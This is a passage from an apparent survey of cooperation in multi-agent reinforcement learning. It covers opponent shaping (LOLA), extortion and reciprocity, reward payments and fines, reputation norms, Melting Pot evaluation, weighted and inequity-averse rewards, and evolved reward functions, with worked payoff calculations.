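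Harsher punishment can't lower the threshold below one half, because an agent that defects always gets at least 1. Milder punishments need a higher chance of meeting again. Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating one round after the defector does, so a single defection gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, and cooperation pays only if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. Discounting future rewards raises the thresholds further. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, the harsh partner's threshold rises from 0.50 to about 0.56.

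Cooperation is possible when the condition holds, but it is not guaranteed. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if both agents always defect, neither gains by cooperating alone, however often they meet. The independent learners that averaged −1.98 ended up defecting even though their discount factor of 0.96 was far above the threshold for their payoffs.

### Learning that takes the partner's learning into account

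Foerster and colleagues' remedy, known as LOLA after the title of their paper, starts from the fact that the partner is about to learn something from the current policies. A LOLA agent's update works as follows:

1. It predicts the partner's next learning step, assuming that the partner simply climbs its own reward: Δθ₂ = η ∇_θ₂ V₂.
2. It works out its own return after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).
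3. It changes its own parameters in the direction that raises this later return.

This adds a second term to the ordinary update:

Δθ₁ = α ∇_θ₁ V₁ + αη (∇_θ₂ V₁)ᵀ ∇_θ₁ ∇_θ₂ V₂

Here α is the agent's own learning rate and η is the rate it assumes for the partner. In the added term, ∇_θ₂ V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when its partner's policy changes. The other factor measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which the partner learns.

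The added term does not help in a single round. The partner gains more by defecting when agent 1 cooperates more, so the term also pushes agent 1 towards defection. If agent 1 remembers the last round, it can cooperate after its partner cooperates and defect after its partner defects, so that the partner's reward rises as the partner cooperates more. The added term strengthens this reciprocity, because agent 1 earns 3 or 4 more points a round when its partner cooperates than when its partner defects.

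Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to full cooperation. They played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for independent learners. Foerster and colleagues also tested a grid version called the Coin Game, in which an agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is its colour. Independent learners picked up coins of either colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when they had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

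Foerster and colleagues describe these agents as cooperating out of self-interest. In support of that description, a LOLA agent paired with an independent learner averaged −1.28 a round, while its partner averaged −1.54. When both agents use LOLA, each wrongly models the other as a simple learner. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they act as if they could shape their partner without having to adapt to its shaping of them.

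#### Extortion and how it turns into cooperation

An advantage of this kind can be much larger than −1.28 against −1.54. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force its own gains over mutual defection to be a fixed multiple of the other's. With the payoffs 3, 5, 0 and 1, one such policy cooperates 85% of the time after mutual cooperation, 50% after being exploited, 27% after exploiting its partner, and never after mutual defection. Against this policy, a partner gets 1 a round if it always defects and about 1.9 if it always cooperates, which is its best reply. The player using the policy then gets about 3.7, a gain over mutual defection three times as large as its partner's.

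Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that learning agents discover such policies. Unlike naive learners, which see only the current episode, their agents keep a memory that spans many episodes, so they can observe how a partner's behaviour shifts after each of its updates. The agents' return covers all those episodes, which makes it worthwhile to use early ones to change the partner's behaviour.

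Even when they started out always defecting, the learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners. When two extorters then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate, because each one's policy gave the other more reward for cooperating more. Without naive learners in the group, the learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, since none of them could watch another learn. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, without being told which were which.

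Meulemans and colleagues repeated the test in a two-player version of Cleanup where agents can temporarily freeze each other. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. When trained against naive partners, they got those partners to do more of the cleaning. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained with the earlier methods, because the river was cleaner and there was less freezing.

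Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed the need for two kinds of learner. Their agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per episode. Half of an agent's episodes are against another learner and half against a fixed policy drawn at random. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it must infer this from the moves and adapt during the episode while its network stays fixed.

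Weis and colleagues separately tested each step that leads from this ability to cooperation. An agent trained only against the fixed policies learned to find the best reply to each one within the episode. A new agent trained against that adaptable agent learned to extort it. Two extorters trained against each other became cooperative. In the mixed group, the agents faced these pressures together and settled on cooperation.

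Without the fixed policies, the agents ended in mutual defection. They also defected when Weis and colleagues told them at the start of an episode whom they faced, which left them nothing to infer. Cooperation in this game therefore depended on each agent being open to exploitation and unsure of its partner. The experiment covers only this one two-player game, so it's not yet known whether the method works in something like Harvest.

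### Paying and fining

Agents can also change each other's rewards directly. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, an agent always gains 1 point by defecting, but its cooperation is worth 2 points to its partner. If one agent gave the other between 1 and 2 of its own points for cooperating, both would therefore be better off.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely finds such payments. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, illustrate why with an escape game. One agent must pay a cost of 1 to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door and collect 10. Paying the lever-puller 2 is clearly worth it, but the payment changes the puller's behaviour only after several learning updates, which usually fall in later episodes. Within the episode, the payer sees no benefit. Yang and colleagues gave each agent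 a separate network for payments and trained it in this order:

1. The agents play an episode, pay each other and update their policies on what they received.
2. They play another episode with the updated policies.
3. Each agent adjusts its payment network to raise its own earnings in that later episode, minus a cost for the payments it made.

Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In Cleanup, their agents found a nearly optimal division of labour between cleaning and picking.

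In this scheme the payments do not come out of the payer's own income. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, object that this changes the original game by adding outside reward. Their agents instead give away a share of what they earn. Much as in COMA, the size of the share depends on how good the partner's action was for the giver, compared with the average of what the partner might have done. A partner whose action was worse than that average receives nothing. Under this rule, calculations for the prisoner's dilemma put the probability of cooperation above one half, while plain independent learners fell to zero reward. Kong and colleagues describe the method in terms of empathy, but agents give according to how useful the partner has been to them.

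Fining also raises a problem, because the agent that fines loses reward while everyone shares the benefit. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) analyze a game where five agents each hold 1 point and may put it into a pool, which is tripled and split equally among all five. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If each of the other four fines a non-contributor by an amount f, an agent is better off contributing once 4f exceeds 0.4, or f exceeds 0.1. In their experiments, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation even when the punisher lost up to 1.4 points for each fine it imposed. Fines of 0.2 did so only if the punisher lost at most 0.4.

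The calculation assumes that agents fine each other. In Tang and colleagues' method, a built-in rule determines when they do. Each agent trains a network to recognise which of its partner's actions hurt it most, fines those actions in proportion, and fines less often when earlier fines have not reduced defection. Without the ability to recognise defection, the group's reward in the Coin Game dropped from 24.6 to 0.01. When agents can instead choose whether to fine, as in the original Cleanup and Harvest, ordinary learners often fail to develop useful punishment, even with a beam that takes 50 points from the target and only 1 from the agent that fires it.

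### Reputation

Retaliation requires the same partner to come back. Reputation can replace the partner's memory with that of a wider group, so that an agent that defects today pays for it with somebody else tomorrow. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives early results from 500 learners that meet at random for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent sees whether it and its partner have a good or a bad reputation. After the round, a central judge updates the reputations by a fixed rule, called a social norm:

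| What the agent did | Stern Judging | Simple Standing | Image Score | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a good partner | good | good | good | good |
| Cooperated with a bad partner | bad | good | good | bad |
| Defected on a good partner | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Defected on a bad partner | good | good | bad | bad |
| What the 500 agents learned | cooperation | cooperation | defection | defection |

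Under both norms that worked, an agent can refuse to help a bad partner and keep its good reputation. With Image Score or Shunning, refusing to help a defector damages the agent's own reputation, so agents have no reason to punish defectors.

Even under a good norm, agents that cooperate only with partners with good reputations compete at first with agents that always defect. The population shifts to cooperation only after enough agents discriminate in this way, and Stern Judging requires fewer of them than Simple Standing. These results depend on a judge that sees every move and publishes correct verdicts. Chiva Gil plans to replace the judge with messages between agents, which could be mistaken or dishonest.

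### When the partner cannot repay

All these mechanisms produce conditional cooperation. An agent gains by helping because somebody will return the help or pay for it, punish a refusal with retaliation or a fine, or tell others what the agent did. The clearest test is to remove these responses and see whether the agent still helps.

Hughes and colleagues trained two agents in separate rooms, each on its own reward. The only way to affect the other agent was to press a button. In one game, one agent had all the apples and could send those it hadn't eaten to the other room. In another, it could add apples to the other room from an outside store. The agent in the other room could not respond. Self-interested learners did not press the button in either game, even when giving would not reduce their own supply. They also did not destroy a richer neighbour's apples when they could have done so without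 gaining any. Agents did give when their reward also included a penalty for earning more than others.

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, so the others could not retaliate. The armed agent took over a territory, used the beam to keep the others out and harvested the apples there sustainably. It collected more apples than the unarmed agents while moving over a smaller part of the map. Perolat and colleagues also found that inequality was higher on maps where walls made it easier to shut others out.

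A partner who will not return cannot retaliate. A reputation system can then give an agent a reason to cooperate, but only while others are watching. If an agent trained on its own reward still helps a departing stranger in private, the cause is something other than that reward, such as a habit carried over from situations where helping was rewarded.

### Meeting unfamiliar groups

Like the Hanabi and Overcooked teams, agents trained on individual rewards can adapt too closely to familiar partners, and they may never have met an agent that tried to exploit them. Melting Pot, a set of test environments from DeepMind, measures how trained agents cope with unfamiliar agents. Its first version, introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it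 to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 games, including Clean Up and versions of Harvest. Most of the games have mixed motives.

Researchers may train their agents in a game for any length of time and by any method. The test then places these agents in the same game with others they have never met. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, which shows whether they still cooperate alongside a few unfamiliar agents. In visitor mode, they are the minority and must adapt to the majority's conventions without further training. Agapiou and colleagues trained each of their own baseline agents for a billion steps and repeated the training three times per game.

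The score is the average return of the tested agents alone, so an agent that exploits its hosts can score as well as one that cooperates with them. Agapiou and colleagues chose this measure because it works in every game, including those of pure conflict, where the total of all returns is always zero. They suggest also recording how the hosts fare when the tested agents join them. This second measure matters more for understanding how agents treat others, since it would show whether the tested agents gained by making their hosts worse off.

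### The case for individual rewards

The practical argument for individual rewards is that a team reward is often unavailable. Different companies or people train their agents separately and have no reason to merge their goals. Hughes and colleagues add that in realistic settings the group's total reward may be private information.

Individual rewards also leave conflicts of interest intact, so agents can learn to tell an honest partner from an exploiter. Du and colleagues argue that dealing with strangers requires both reciprocity towards like-minded partners and resistance to exploitation. The experiments with LOLA and mixed groups support this in small games. Those agents did not learn to cooperate unconditionally, which a defector could have exploited, because doing so would have lowered their reward at some point in training.

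Agapiou and colleagues extend the argument to fairness. They reason that if inventing and enforcing a notion of fairness would resolve a dilemma, agents capable of representing fairness have an incentive to do so. Meulemans and colleagues' two-player Cleanup, where agents shared the cleaning more evenly, modestly supports this. But ordinary learners in the original Cleanup and Harvest faced the same incentive, could fine each other, and still failed to resolve the dilemmas, which counts against it as a general rule. An agent also has this incentive only toward partners that can lower its reward for being unfair. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents that cooperated with equally far-sighted learners extorted naive ones.

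## Setting by hand how much others' gains count

A designer can choose a reward between the individual and team rewards by counting other agents' gains at a reduced weight. The prisoner's dilemma shows how large that weight must be before defecting no longer gives an agent a higher weighted reward than cooperating.

### The threshold in the payoff table

Let w be the weight on the partner's gain and 1 − w the weight on the agent's own. An individual reward then has w = 0, and a team reward has w = 0.5. With the payoffs used earlier (3, 5, 0 and 1), the agent's training reward is:

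| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 5w |
| **Agent defects** | 5(1 − w) | 1 |

The rewards for mutual cooperation and mutual defection don't depend on w, because both agents gain the same amount. Against a cooperator, cooperating pays more when 3 > 5(1 − w), or w > 0.4. Against a defector, it pays more when 5w > 1, or w > 0.2. Cooperation therefore becomes the better move in every case at w = 0.4, where the agent counts its partner's gain two-thirds as much as its own. (At exactly 0.4, it earns the same by exploiting a cooperator as by cooperating.)

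For other payoffs, the two conditions are

w > (T − R)/(T − S) and w > (P − S)/(T − S)

The first removes the motive of greed, and the second removes the motive of fear. When a weight removes only fear, one agent can end up exploiting the other. At w = 0.3, an agent does best to defect on a cooperator (3.5 against 3) and to cooperate with a defector (1.5 against 1). Two such agents can settle into a stable pattern in which one defects and gains 5 while the other cooperates and gains 0.

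The threshold can also be higher than an equal split. In the earlier example with R = 4, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 3, greed disappears at 0.2 but fear only at 0.6, so a team reward left a coordination problem. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rises from 5 to 7 in the original table, the greed threshold rises to 4/7, or about 0.57, and a team reward favours exploitation.

### Measuring the threshold in larger games

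Willis and colleagues use this threshold to measure how severe a dilemma is. In the sharing scheme described earlier, the self-interest level is the largest share s of its own reward that each agent can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. The lower the level, the more severe the dilemma. For two agents, s is 1 − w, so the prisoner's dilemma has a self-interest level of 0.6.

In larger groups, agents tend to have to give away more of their rewards before cooperating benefits them. Take the earlier game in which each agent may put 1 point into a pool, now with n agents and a multiplier of k. Each agent keeps a share s of its own rewards. After the exchange of rewards, an agent that contributes gains k/n, whatever the value of s, and loses s, so contributing benefits it when s < k/n. If the pool triples, s must be below 60% in a group of five and below 20% in a group of fifteen.

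A game such as Clean Up has no payoff table from which to calculate the level, so Willis and colleagues estimate it by training:

1. One agent learns the game alone. More agents join one at a time, each trained on its own reward, until the group is complete.
2. The same agents continue training while s falls in steps, with 9,000 episodes at each step.
3. The estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total at any step.

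The test is strict because the agents start out selfish. If they learn to cooperate at a given s, agents that start differently probably will too. Willis and colleagues ran the procedure five times for each game.

In Commons Harvest, a seven-agent version of Harvest, groups of up to four selfish agents managed the apples well, but groups of five to seven stripped the map. An agent that picks an apple gets its full value, while everyone shares the cost of slower regrowth, so each agent's part of the cost shrinks as the group grows. Sharing rewards reversed the collapse:

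| Share of its own reward each agent kept | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group total, Commons Harvest | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |
| Group total, Clean Up | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 |

The estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At 0.29, an agent in a group of seven counts its own apple about two and a half times as much as an apple picked by any one of the others. A full team reward would put the self-interest level at 0.14. Willis and colleagues also trained new groups directly at fixed levels, and in both games the groups at the estimated level outperformed the rest, including those with a team reward. They suggest that the larger individual share makes it easier for an agent to tell which of its actions led to rewards.

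The method can also show that a game is not a dilemma. In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points split among all five agents. Sharing rewards did not help in this game. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later when others eat the new ones. Even a purely selfish agent therefore does better by eating green mushrooms, although agents trained without the gradual build-up never learned this.

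### Raising the weight during training

Partial sharing can also serve as a stage on the way to a full team reward. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system mentioned earlier, controlled a team of five heroes that win or lose together. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a setting called team spirit, written τ, which mixes a hero's own reward ρ_i with the team's average ρ̄:

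r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero learns only from its own rewards, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same reward. The designers ultimately wanted τ = 1, but they started lower because this reduces noise in early training and lets each hero learn to fight.

The earlier gathering example shows the size of this effect. Suppose an agent's choice changes its gain by 1, and each of its four teammates' gains varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. At τ = 0.5, the agent's choice changes its training reward by 0.6, and its teammates add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At τ = 1, its choice changes the reward by only 0.2, and the noise rises to 0.2. The noisier signal does less harm once the agents have learned the basic skills.

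### One prosocial agent in a stag hunt

Changing one agent's reward sometimes changes how its partner learns. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies this in the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or forage. Foraging always gives a modest reward, while hunting gives a high reward if both players hunt and a low one to a player who hunts alone. Both prefer to hunt together, but each fears that the other will forage.

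Their prosocial agents use the weighted reward from the payoff table, with α as the weight on the partner. Suppose that hunting together pays 2 each, foraging pays 1 and hunting alone pays −2. A selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt with probability p should hunt when

2p − 2(1 − p) > 1

which requires p > 0.75. With α = 0.5, hunting alone is worth −0.5, the average of −2 and the partner's 1. Foraging while the partner hunts is also worth −0.5, because the agent now counts the partner's loss. The agent should then hunt whenever p > 0.375. It needs half as much confidence, and each time it hunts it gives its partner more reason to hunt as well.

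Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in two-player stag hunts, making either agent put more weight on its partner's reward widens the range of starting beliefs that lead both to hunt. In simulations, one prosocial agent in a pair helped almost as much as two. The prosocial agent's own payoffs also rose, so even a designer who cares only about that agent's payoffs could have reason to make it value its partner's.

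The effect weakened in larger groups. When four agents interacted only with a fifth, central agent, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. When all five interacted with each other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the lowest effort among five players sets the result for all, even a fully prosocial group coordinated poorly.

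Training can also fail to find the better outcome. In a grid version, a stag chases the nearest agent and injures it unless both agents step on it together. Agents that move at random rarely do this, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag that chases it. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that selfish play is better against a partner that can't adapt, and that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

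### Weights that depend on who is ahead

In the schemes so far, the weight is the same whether the partner is rich or poor. Hughes and colleagues used a reward that depends on the comparison, taken from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(r_i − r_j, 0)

The α term penalises agent i for earning less than others, and the β term penalises it for earning more. Hughes and colleagues describe the two as simplified models of envy and guilt.

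With two agents, the reward is again a weighted sum of their gains. An agent that is ahead receives (1 − β) times its own gain plus β times its partner's. An agent that is behind receives (1 + α) times its own gain minus α times its partner's. In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt removes the motive to exploit a cooperator at β = 0.4, the same threshold as before. Envy makes cooperating with a defector even worse, so with enough guilt the game becomes a stag hunt, in which both agents want to cooperate only if the other does.

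In Cleanup and Harvest, agents earn rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards step by step would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues gave each agent a running total in which older rewards count for less, let every agent see all the totals, and calculated the penalties from them.

Guilt helped mainly in Cleanup, and envy helped only in Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents reached a high total, with two agents regularly cleaning the river. Cleaning grows apples for others, so it is the quickest way for an agent that is ahead to shrink its guilt penalty. Envy did not help there, because fining an idle agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, while a single envious agent among five could keep the group from stripping the map by fining those that overharvested. However, the fines destroyed a large part of what the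 group gained.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared. They conclude that the terms work largely by giving agents early feedback. Overharvesting hurts an agent only much later, but the penalty for being ahead arrives while the agent is still harvesting.

Kim and Sycara (2025) later found, in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, that inequity-averse agents failed to learn Cleanup effectively in a version where four agents started at fixed places, some near the waste and some near the apples. The success in the original experiments may therefore depend on details of the game or on the choice of α and β.

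### Target splits and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues gave agents a preferred split of rewards, which they call social value orientation (SVO) after a concept in social psychology. They describe each split by an angle:

θ = arctan(average gain of the others / own gain)

The angle is 0° if only the agent gains, 45° if the agent and the others gain equally, and 90° if only the others gain. The agent's reward is

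U_i = r_i − k · |θ_SVO − θ|

where θ_SVO is its target angle and k sets the strength of the penalty for missing it. The agent still receives its own gain in full. The angle measures only proportions, so gains of 1 and 1 satisfy a 45° target as well as gains of 5 and 5.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, with five drawn at random for each episode. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the agents' targets varied around an average. The table covers Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. Equality runs from 0, when one agent receives everything, to 1, when all receive the same.

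| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruistic populations had high total rewards, but a few agents received most of them. Some agents had to eat the apples even though every agent preferred that the others gain. Most altruists specialised in supporting the group, while a few specialised in harvesting, against their own targets. Mixed populations avoided this inequality because their members already differed. In Cleanup, the mixed population earned more than three times the total of the altruistic one and shared it much more equally.

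In the mixed populations, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and more often left the last apple in a patch. They also went to clean while apples were still in view, and kept further away from others when harvesting. These behaviours are cooperative, but the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets specified, because their reward also included their own apples.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found that giving agents in a population varied targets produces varied policies across several kinds of dilemma. An agent trained to respond well to these policies did better with unfamiliar partners in some situations, but not all.

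### Random weights that agents can't see clearly

In a population with fixed weights, an agent can learn to cooperate without ever checking how its partner behaves. Baker made the weights change between episodes and hid part of the information about them. At the start of each episode, the training program

1. splits the agents into random groups, including groups of one;
2. draws random weights within each group, scales them so that each agent's weights add up to 1, and sets the weights between groups to 0;
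3. gives each agent a noisy reading of the weights and tells it how noisy the reading is, with a separately drawn noise level for each agent.

An agent that can't tell from its reading whether the other is a friend has to judge by what the other does. Baker compares this to a team task that only one member knows, so the others must follow that member's lead. Similarly, in economics, David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that rational players may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times if each is unsure of the other's payoffs.

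During testing, every agent counted only its own gains and knew this exactly. The agents still cooperated and reciprocated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while agents with purely selfish training ended in mutual defection. When Baker trained agents in teams that shared rewards equally and knew it, they never learned reciprocity.

Baker also tested whether agents respond to how others treat third parties. Three agents took turns playing the prisoner's dilemma while all three watched. Baker replaced one with a program that always defects or always cooperates, and kept the tested agent out until the last round. That agent usually matched the program's earlier behaviour, though they had never played each other. Agents trained without noise in their readings never learned this. Results were much weaker in a harder test, where agents had to remember over many rounds which partner had cooperated.

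In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other gain 2 each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the one it chose gains 1. Selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing, while agents trained with random reward weights formed pairs that often lasted the whole episode.

This cooperation can harm an agent left out of it. In Oasis, a simulated physical world, three agents can attack one another and there is only enough food for two. With random, uncertain weights, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, a sign that the other two had formed a coalition and kept it away from the food. Agents trained in a fixed team of two held the food more reliably, so Baker attributes the remaining failures to the difficulty of learning.

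### Adjusting the balance while agents learn

In all these methods, the designer chooses the weights or the range from which they are drawn. *D3C* (Gemp, Duéñez-Guzmán and McKee, 2020) instead lets agents learn how to mix their rewards, guided by a measure of how much selfish play reduces the group's welfare. This measure, which economists call the price of anarchy, is the ratio of the welfare agents could reach by coordinating perfectly to the welfare they reach at a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best total is 6 and the equilibrium total is 2, so the ratio is 3.

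The exact ratio is hard to calculate in a large game, so Gemp and colleagues derived an upper bound that agents can estimate with little computation during learning. The agents then change their mixtures to lower the bound. When they can't calculate how the bound depends on the mixtures, they try small random changes and move towards those that lower it. The method improved results for each agent and for the group in several dilemmas, including a road network with Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows everyone down because drivers each pick their own fastest route.

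Kim and Sycara adjust the learning step instead of the reward. Since a weighted sum of returns has a gradient that is the same weighted sum of the separate gradients, fixed weights amount to a fixed compromise between two directions of change. One direction, g_ind, raises the agent's own return, and the other, g_col, raises the group's average. The two conflict when their inner product is negative, so that a step along one lowers the other. Kim and Sycara's method, FCGrad, then does the following:

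- If the directions don't conflict, it uses the weighted sum (1 − β)g_ind + βg_col.
- If they conflict and the agent's own return is no higher than the group's average, it uses g_ind without the part that points against g_col.
- If they conflict and the agent's own return is higher, it uses g_col without the part that points against g_ind.

In the second case, the step is

g = g_ind − (g_ind · g_col / ‖g_col‖²) g_col

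For example, if g_ind = (1, 0) and g_col = (−1, 1), the step is (0.5, 0.5). This step raises the agent's own return and, to a first approximation, leaves the group's unchanged. Agents that are behind work on their own return, while agents that are ahead work on the group's, which pulls all returns towards the average.

The advantage was clearest in Cleanup. With a collective reward, one agent took most of the apples and another mainly cleaned. With FCGrad, the four agents earned similar amounts, and their average return was about as high as with the collective reward. The Gini coefficient, in which 0 means perfect equality, was 0.22 with FCGrad and 0.56 with the collective reward. In a coin game where 15 of every 16 coins belonged to one agent, it was 0.01 with FCGrad and 0.47 with the collective reward.

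Kim and Sycara proved that a small enough step lowers neither the agent's own return nor the group's average. The proof covers only one agent's step, and the steps that other agents take at the same time can still lower both. Their proof that all returns become equal assumes that conflicts keep recurring, and they note that this may not hold in practice.

Another limit is that the method has no effect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where an agent can adjust only its probability of cooperating. Raising that probability always lowers the agent's own return and raises the group's, so removing the conflicting part of the update leaves a step of zero and the agent stays where it started. The method needs a game in which some changes help the agent or the group without hurting the other.

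### When a shared reward breaks learning

Changing the weights can also make training fail in new ways. Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms on their 20 environments with private rewards, weighted rewards and the team average. In 11 environments, moving from private to weighted rewards changed which family of algorithms did best. In a negotiation game, one algorithm settled on policies with negative returns in three of seven runs under private rewards, but its returns were positive under weighted rewards.

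The sharpest contrast came from a six-agent game modelled on the Apache open-source project. Three related algorithms produced undefined values in all 39 runs with weighted rewards and all 39 with the team average, while 35 of 39 runs with private rewards finished normally. The agents in the failed runs never reached a working policy, so these failures are not defection. Pant and Yu could not say whether the cause was the link to partners' payoffs, the rewards' greater variation or their larger size. A designer who sees cooperation fail after a change of weights should therefore check first whether the algorithm was still learning.

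Learning can also fail because an agent never sees the help it receives. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2026) built a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if both doors open. The first agent to use the key must therefore drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there.

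An agent loses no reward by dropping the key, and doing so can triple its reward from 0.5 to 1.5. Yet all nine algorithms that Malenfant and Richards tried opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and COMA, which are designed to assign credit within teams, learned to drop the key less often than random agents do. Telling agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help.

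Agents that used a simple policy gradient method succeeded once they also received a record of their own last action, which let them connect dropping the key with the later reward. Their success varied widely between runs, but an extra term in the update, inspired by LOLA, made it more reliable. The more elaborate team methods failed even with the record. The reward in this task already counted the partner's success, and the agents had no reason to compete, so a larger weight on that success could not have supplied the link between dropping the key and the later reward.

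### What a fixed weight produces

Where learning works, a fixed weight can make an agent help a partner that will never repay it or harm one for no gain, depending on the weight's sign. In Hughes and colleagues' button games, guilty agents gave apples away even when this could only reduce their own supply. Envious agents destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, although this earned them nothing.

The same feature makes the agent easy to exploit. Suppose an agent with w = 0.5 cooperates with a selfish agent that defects in the prisoner's dilemma. The selfish agent gains 5 and the cooperator gains 0. Defecting too would reduce the cooperator's training reward from 2.5 to 1, so training keeps reinforcing cooperation with a partner that exploits it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents were quite exploitable and needed a population made up largely of agents like themselves.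 Baker's agents resisted defectors because their training had given them reasons to tell partners apart, which a known, constant weight does not provide.

A fixed weight also rewards an agent for helping only when the help raises the number used to measure the other's gain. In the orchard example, that number is the neighbour's apple count, so an agent that blocks its neighbour's path or crowds it out of a favourite spot loses nothing unless the count falls. If the neighbour's owner decides that clean water matters more than apples, the agent will keep supplying apples until a designer changes the measure.

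## Letting selection choose the reward weights

A designer who sets reward weights by hand has to know how much others' gains should count, and the best amount varies between games. In Willis and colleagues' study, for example, groups of agents could keep a larger share of their own rewards in Commons Harvest than in Clean Up. Designers can instead let selection find the reward function. Agents learn their policies in an inner loop, while the outer loop introduced earlier scores them and keeps the reward functions of those that do best. Researchers call this score fitness, as in biology.

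Learning and selection can use different measures. An agent might learn from a reward that counts its neighbours' apples while its fitness counts only the apples it picks itself. Whether such a reward survives depends on the fitness measure and on which agents play together.

### Rewards that differ from fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward function for a given learner as the one that leads to the highest fitness:

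r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

Here h is the whole history of an agent that learns from reward function r in a randomly drawn environment, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments. Under this definition, r does not have to resemble F.

In their first experiment, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for each step on which it is not hungry, and eating removes hunger for a single step. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best was:

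| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal is usually hungry, and a hungry animal loses 0.04 less reward when it is not thirsty. This gap is effectively a reward for drinking. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone contained such a gap, but when the gap was too large, the animal drank so often that it ate too little.

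In the second experiment, food came in closed boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of the animal's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave the animal a reward for opening boxes. An animal trained on it practised opening boxes while they were still empty and could eat as soon as food arrived.

Singh and colleagues distinguish adaptation through the reward function, which captures what holds in every environment, such as the need for water, from adaptation through learning, by which each animal finds out where the water is. Selection can therefore keep a reward for something that is not part of the fitness measure, provided that pursuing it raises fitness later. A reward for another agent's gains could survive in the same way. However, the animals in these experiments lived alone, so they could not help or exploit one another.

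### Capture the Flag

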